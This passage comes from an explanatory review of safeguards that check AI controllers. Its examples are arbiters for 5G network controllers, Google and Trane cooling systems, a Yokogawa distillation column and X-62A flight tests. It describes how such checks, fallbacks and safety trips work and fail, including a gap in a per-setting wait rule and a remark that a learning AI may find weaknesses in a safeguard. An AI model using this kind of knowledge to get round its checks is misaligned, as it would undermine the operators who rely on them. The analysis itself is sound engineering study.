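In the paper's example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies that a cell uses. It assumes that traffic will stay low, that the remaining capacity is sufficient, and that no other controller needs the carrier. Another controller then predicts a rise in traffic. Neither controller has made a mistake, but the first decision is no longer valid.

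If the carrier is still on, the safeguard can delay or reject the action, or reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off. If the carrier is already off, the safeguard can turn it back on. The choice depends on the importance of the service, the operator's policies, and how urgent each action is and how easy it is to reverse.

Identifying the assumptions is difficult because a neural network doesn't list them. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining four sources:

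- limits that the operator has written down
- a record of conditions when the AI made the decision
- estimates of which inputs influenced the AI most
- evidence of when similar decisions worked in the past

If this information is incomplete, the safeguard may at first accept a decision only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Applied strictly, this rule would cancel almost every decision because traffic changes constantly, so engineers would need to set ranges, such as "traffic on this cell stays below 40%". Belter and Głąbowski expect to relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

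### An arbiter on a test network

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) built a simpler arbiter and tested it on working 5G software with one simulated radio cell. Two virtual networks, called slices, shared the cell's 51 resource blocks (units of radio capacity). Slice 1 was supposed to keep delays to 18 milliseconds or less, and slice 2 needed at least 8 megabits per second.

One controller raised a slice's quota by two blocks when the slice missed its target. An energy controller lowered the cap on the total by two blocks when use was below 72% of the capped capacity, and raised it when use was above 92%. Both controllers followed fixed rules, so the experiment did not test learned behaviour.

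The goals of the quota controller and the energy controller conflict. A larger quota for slice 1 creates spare capacity, which the energy controller treats as waste. The energy controller then lowers the cap, delays grow, and the quota controller requests more blocks.

Slow feedback makes this worse. Applying a command took a median of about 265 milliseconds, but Natanzi and Tang estimated the whole loop's delay at about 7 seconds, mostly because the controllers acted only every 5 seconds. A controller could therefore act twice before seeing the result of its first action, moving a setting by four blocks when two would have been enough.

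The arbiter allowed a change only if it met three conditions:

- The quotas had to fit under the cap, and slice 1 had to keep a minimum quota.
- At least 8 seconds had to have passed since the last change to the same setting.
- The change had to be at least one block.

If proposals conflicted, restoring slice 1's delay came first, then slice 2's throughput, then saving energy. Natanzi and Tang chose 8 seconds so that the result of one change to a setting would be visible before the next. They ran each of four arrangements five times, for six minutes per run, with two periods of heavier traffic.

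| Result | No controllers | Quota controller alone | Both, no arbiter | Both, with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of slice 1's quota, in blocks | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Movement of the cap, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Time slice 2 missed its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Time slice 1 missed its delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The movements exclude the first 40 seconds of each run.

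The arbiter kept both settings almost constant and protected slice 2. But slice 2 performed even worse with the quota controller alone than with both controllers, so conflict between the controllers was not the main cause of its poor performance. A simple limit on slice 1's quota might have protected slice 2 just as well.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the 8-second interval. The arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 because the quotas would not fit under the cap and only 11 because they came too soon after another change. Without the arbiter, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks during the second traffic cycle of the five runs. A movement of two blocks can be a single step, so this is weak evidence of repeated swings.

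Slice 1 missed its delay target most often with the arbiter. The target was a poor measure because the simulated radio missed it more than 80% of the time even without controllers. When Natanzi and Tang fixed the settings near the values the arbiter had reached, slice 1 missed its target 87.0% of the time. They could not fully explain the remaining difference.

The arbiter's rules may also have prevented useful changes. At those settings, quotas of 26 and 18 filled the cap of 44. Raising slice 1's quota to 28 would have exceeded the cap, although the cell had 51 blocks. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting a controller propose linked changes, such as a quota of 28 and a cap of 46, so that the arbiter can check them together.

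The 8-second rule also has a gap because it applies to each setting separately. The energy controller can lower the cap just after slice 1's quota has risen, before its measurements show the effect. A longer interval shared by both settings would close this gap but slow the controllers further.

### The cost of sharing a safeguard

A shared safeguard can stop every controller at once if it fails. A comparable failure in conventional software caused an outage at Google on 12 June 2025. The outage began in Service Control, a system that checks quotas and other policies, according to the company's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The blank fields triggered a bug that made Service Control crash repeatedly in every region.

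Google had released the faulty code region by region, but no policy during that rollout triggered the bug. Separate regional copies of the checker didn't help, because they all received the same bad policy. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on new code gradually, would have exposed the problem in testing. Engineers should introduce both new code and new safeguard rules gradually.

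A shared safeguard can also become a bottleneck. Comparing every pair among *N* controllers takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten controllers and 4,950 for a hundred. Belter and Głąbowski propose comparing only controllers that depend on the same resources. The time left for these comparisons can be short. If the AI takes 500 milliseconds to decide and the command takes 265 milliseconds to apply, a loop that must finish within one second has 235 milliseconds left for all checks.

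If the rules require a wait between changes, faster computers cannot shorten it. If five controllers share one setting and the arbiter allows a change every 8 seconds, each controller gets a turn every 40 seconds on average. An urgent repair may also have to wait because another controller has just made a minor adjustment. The fallback controller therefore needs to be exempt from this wait, but not from the safety limits.

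Engineers can reduce dependence on a shared safeguard by keeping a simple gate beside each controller. The local gates enforce fixed limits, and the shared safeguard checks how actions combine. If the shared safeguard fails, the local gates could let the energy-saving controller switch cells on but not off, while the steering controller continues to work. The network would use more power, but no controller would move users onto a cell that another was about to switch off.

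## What safeguarded AI controllers have achieved in operation

Safeguarded AI controllers have run cooling systems, part of a chemical plant and a fighter aircraft. Real equipment is a harder test than a simulated microgrid or a laboratory pendulum, because sensors drift, the weather changes and the model never matches the machine exactly. But nearly all the published figures come from the companies and agencies that built or ran these systems, which had an interest in their success.

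### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators carried out the recommendations by hand, found this too much effort and asked for the same savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

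Every five minutes, the AI controller received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the controller chose the best combination that met its safety limits. It discarded actions it had low confidence in. The controller ran in the cloud, so the data centre's local control system checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out.

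Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including four for leaving AI control. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid a sudden change in cooling. Operators could overrule the AI at any time, and the system would then run on conventional rules.

Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The historical level predates AI control, so new equipment or a change in the servers' load could explain part of the gain. Google accepted smaller savings by keeping the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed.

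Gamble and Gao don't say how much extra energy this caution used, or how often the local system refused an action. One action every five minutes is about 105,000 a year. A 1% refusal rate would mean about 1,000 refusals a year, and the published account is consistent with that many or with none.

### Two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar controller with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The controller ran two chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of a building. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

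The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures. It could check an action limit directly, but a measurement limit required a prediction. At each step, it considered about 100,000 permitted actions. A group of neural networks predicted the result of each, and the AI kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions, *u* is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay at or below 10 °C and α is 2. If the networks predict an average of 9 °C with a spread of 0.3, μ + ασ is 9.6 and the AI keeps the action as an option. With the same average but a spread of 0.6, the total is 10.2 and the AI discards the action.

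The AI's internal check relied on its own networks, so it failed if they all made the same mistake. The building management system provided a second check and could change an action before it reached the equipment. If the AI found no safe action, it returned control to the plant's ordinary rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues measured energy savings by having the AI and the ordinary rules control each plant on alternate days for three months. They left out the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed complex. Trane had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand, so the savings over an untuned plant would probably be larger. The savings were smaller on hot days with heavy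 loads, because the equipment was already running near capacity and the AI had few choices.

The AI stayed within its limits on measurements about as often as the ordinary rule-based controller did. Some of these limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers had to revise them with Trane. At other times, the limits on actions together ruled out every action. The building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance.

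The trials also show why a second check benefits from its own sensors. Some of the chillers' thermometers drifted, and the readings from one jumped when someone recalibrated it. The AI learned to correct for some of this drift. A safety check that used the same thermometers without the correction would have compared the wrong temperature with the limit.

The software retrained the AI every day, mainly on the results of the AI's own actions. Records of control by the ordinary rules were less useful because those rules repeated the same actions so often that the networks learned to ignore the action when predicting its result. The managers' judgement affected the AI through the revised limits, not through labels on individual decisions.

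*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It also questions whether public evidence shows that Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning, although Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe the controller's algorithm as similar to theirs.

### A distillation column in Japan

For 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI controller run a distillation column in a plant. Yokogawa (2022) announced this as a world first. The AI had learned by reinforcement learning on a simulator. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points.

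The AI set two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had failed at this because rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly, so operators had worked the valves by hand.

The engineers gave the AI authority in stages. They first checked its behaviour against past plant data. Operators then reviewed its proposals on live data and entered the valve settings themselves. The AI controlled the valves directly only after both stages. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which prevent an operation unless certain conditions are met, and its emergency shutdown system. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control.

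All the product met its specification, and the companies report that "basically, no human intervention was required". Yokogawa's later, undated *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa doesn't say whether anyone stopped it. A record of those calls would be useful for training and for testing the safeguard, because each call marks a time when an experienced operator had doubts, and the plant data would show whether the doubts were justified.

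Yokogawa then revised the model using the plant's data, and the new version began running in April 2022. It ran for almost a year before the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI*. The AI cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40%, according to Yokogawa (2023). This figure does not cover the whole plant's steam use.

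In the later account, the AI is still in routine use and keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level. Staff hope to narrow this to 2% and want to try the method on the downstream polymerization process. One of them rates the AI's reliability at 100%, but even after a full year without a failure, the true rate could still be about one failure every four months, at 95% confidence.

### Learned flight control on the X-62A

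The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. AI first flew it in late 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that those flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

The aircraft's safeguard has two layers. The Air Current describes the first as an automatic system, proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the AI. The second layer is the safety pilot, who can disconnect the AI at any time.

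In September 2023, the AI flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme made 21 test flights, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. These statements cover only the pilots' own decisions, and neither source gives the number of automatic safety trips. The outcomes of the dogfights are classified.

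Pilots' comments changed the AI's training. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied AI for these flights, says in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

In 2025, students at the school tested AI that tried to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that at least five versions flew in about half a dozen flights. One version banked right and pushed the nose over to turn left, so the crew floated in their seats. A safety pilot who disconnected the AI whenever it did something unfamiliar might have stopped a manoeuvre like this one unnecessarily.

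The crew took over at the end of each test, whether the AI had dodged the missile, failed to dodge it or exceeded a safety limit. The total number of takeovers would therefore be a poor measure of safety, and the number that followed an exceeded limit is not public. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 test points and that engineers could develop and test changes to the AI within hours. The safety trips don't depend on the AI's software, which helps when it can change that quickly.

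Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release from August, describes 27 AI intercepts of a live jet over the latest eight flights. Earlier AI on the aircraft used simulated target data, but this one used an onboard infrared sensor, so a sensor fault could now give it false target data. The company doesn't say how many intercepts were attempted or how often the safeguards tripped.

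### Testing the safeguard by trying to break the limits

If an AI controller rarely comes near a limit, its flights are a poor test of the safeguard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, includes separate tests in which a scripted controller replaces the neural network so that engineers can focus on collision avoidance.

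On the X-62A, a human pilot did the provoking. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. Their safeguard repeatedly simulated an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculated the margin *h* that the manoeuvre would leave. It then mixed the pilot's command with the escape command:

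command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

λ = *e*^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how sharply the safeguard takes over. With β at 1, the safeguard has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 50% at 0.7, and full control at zero. Unlike a safety trip, the safeguard usually leaves the pilot some control.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits in all 14 test scenarios. The g-force limit worked differently, by capping the command. The measured force exceeded this limit by fractions of a g because the model simplified how the aircraft responds to a command.

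The safeguard also stepped in farther from the altitude floor than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed as control shifted between it and the pilot. Singletary and colleagues suggest that a different mixing function could reduce both problems, but reducing the bobbing would leave the pilot with less control near the limit.

These flights tested the safeguard on real hardware, but with a human in the AI's place. The same is true of the ground-collision system that saved an unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. In principle, both results should also apply to an AI, because neither safeguard depends on who gave the command. However, an AI that keeps learning may find weaknesses that a pilot would not look for.

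### Networks and power grids

Most trials in networks and grids have not given AI direct control. For example, the AI agents for the six-city optical network ran offline, and GridOptions leaves every decision to the operator.

Such trials cannot show what happens after hundreds of the AI's own actions have changed the network. The alternate-day comparison in the two buildings is a good standard for judging any savings that an operator or vendor reports from direct control. A percentage saving measured against the previous year's consumption is much weaker evidence, because traffic and equipment change from year to year.

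### How the safeguards compare

| System | Check on the AI's actions | View separate from the AI's | What takes over | Operators' influence on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Local control system with its own limits | Separate software, no separate sensors described | Conventional rules | None described for the direct controller's training |
| Commercial buildings | Building management system | Probably the same sensors | Conventional rules | Managers revised the limits |
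| Distillation column | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Probably separate for the shutdown | Normal plant control | Staff reviewed proposals and supplied data for a new version |
| X-62A | More than 200 automatic limits | Partly separate, through the safety pilot | Safety pilot | Pilots' comments became training constraints |

The local check in Google's design can stop a command that breaks a limit, including one that was garbled on its way from the cloud. But if the check reads the same thermometers as the AI, it cannot detect that a room is hotter than they show. The chemical plant is probably better protected against wrong readings, because the international standard for process plants requires control and safety systems to be separate. This is an inference from normal practice, since Yokogawa doesn't describe the sensors behind the shutdown system.

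The safety pilot has the most clearly separate view, since a person can see the other aircraft and feel the acceleration. But a pilot reacts too slowly for the fastest dangers, so the automatic limits have to handle those. For example, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour would meet in just over a second.

When operators' judgement influenced the AI, engineers first turned it into a limit, a training constraint or a revised model. Ciena's design instead sends the operator's input directly to the learning algorithms. Going through engineers is slower, but they can examine a new rule before the AI learns from it, and a single careless approval does not become a training example.

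### The missing figures

| System | Time under AI control | Reported result | Reported interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Nine months by mid-2018 | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | No count |
| Commercial buildings | Alternate days for three months at each site | 9% and 13% less energy | Limits met about as often as under the ordinary rules |
| Distillation column | 35 days, then almost a year before adoption | 40% less steam for level control | "Basically" none by people in the 35 days |
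| X-62A, 2022–2023 | 21 flights | Dogfight results classified | None by pilots, no count of automatic trips |
| X-62A, 2026 | Eight flights | 27 intercepts | No count |

The results in the table leave out the most important figure, the false-block rate, so they don't show how much useful action the safeguards prevented. They also leave out the number of harmful actions the safeguards stopped. The savings and the intercepts show that the AI could do its job within the limits, but they would look the same if the safeguard had never been needed.

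There is also no comparison of results with and without the safeguard. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues explain that they could not measure the effect of each protective measure because the trials were short and conditions kept changing. In a chemical plant, such a comparison would be reckless because it would require switching off the interlocks.

Engineers could get some of these figures without removing any protection. The two buildings already alternated between the AI and the ordinary rules, so a log of the building system's corrections would show which controller needed more of them. A chemical plant could compare interlock activations in the same way. For the X-62A, Lockheed Martin says that its engineers can recreate the AI's flight behaviour in simulation. They could replay each safety trip without the limit that triggered it and see whether the aircraft would have been in danger. The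 result would depend on the simulator's accuracy, and DARPA's first flights had already differed from the simulations.
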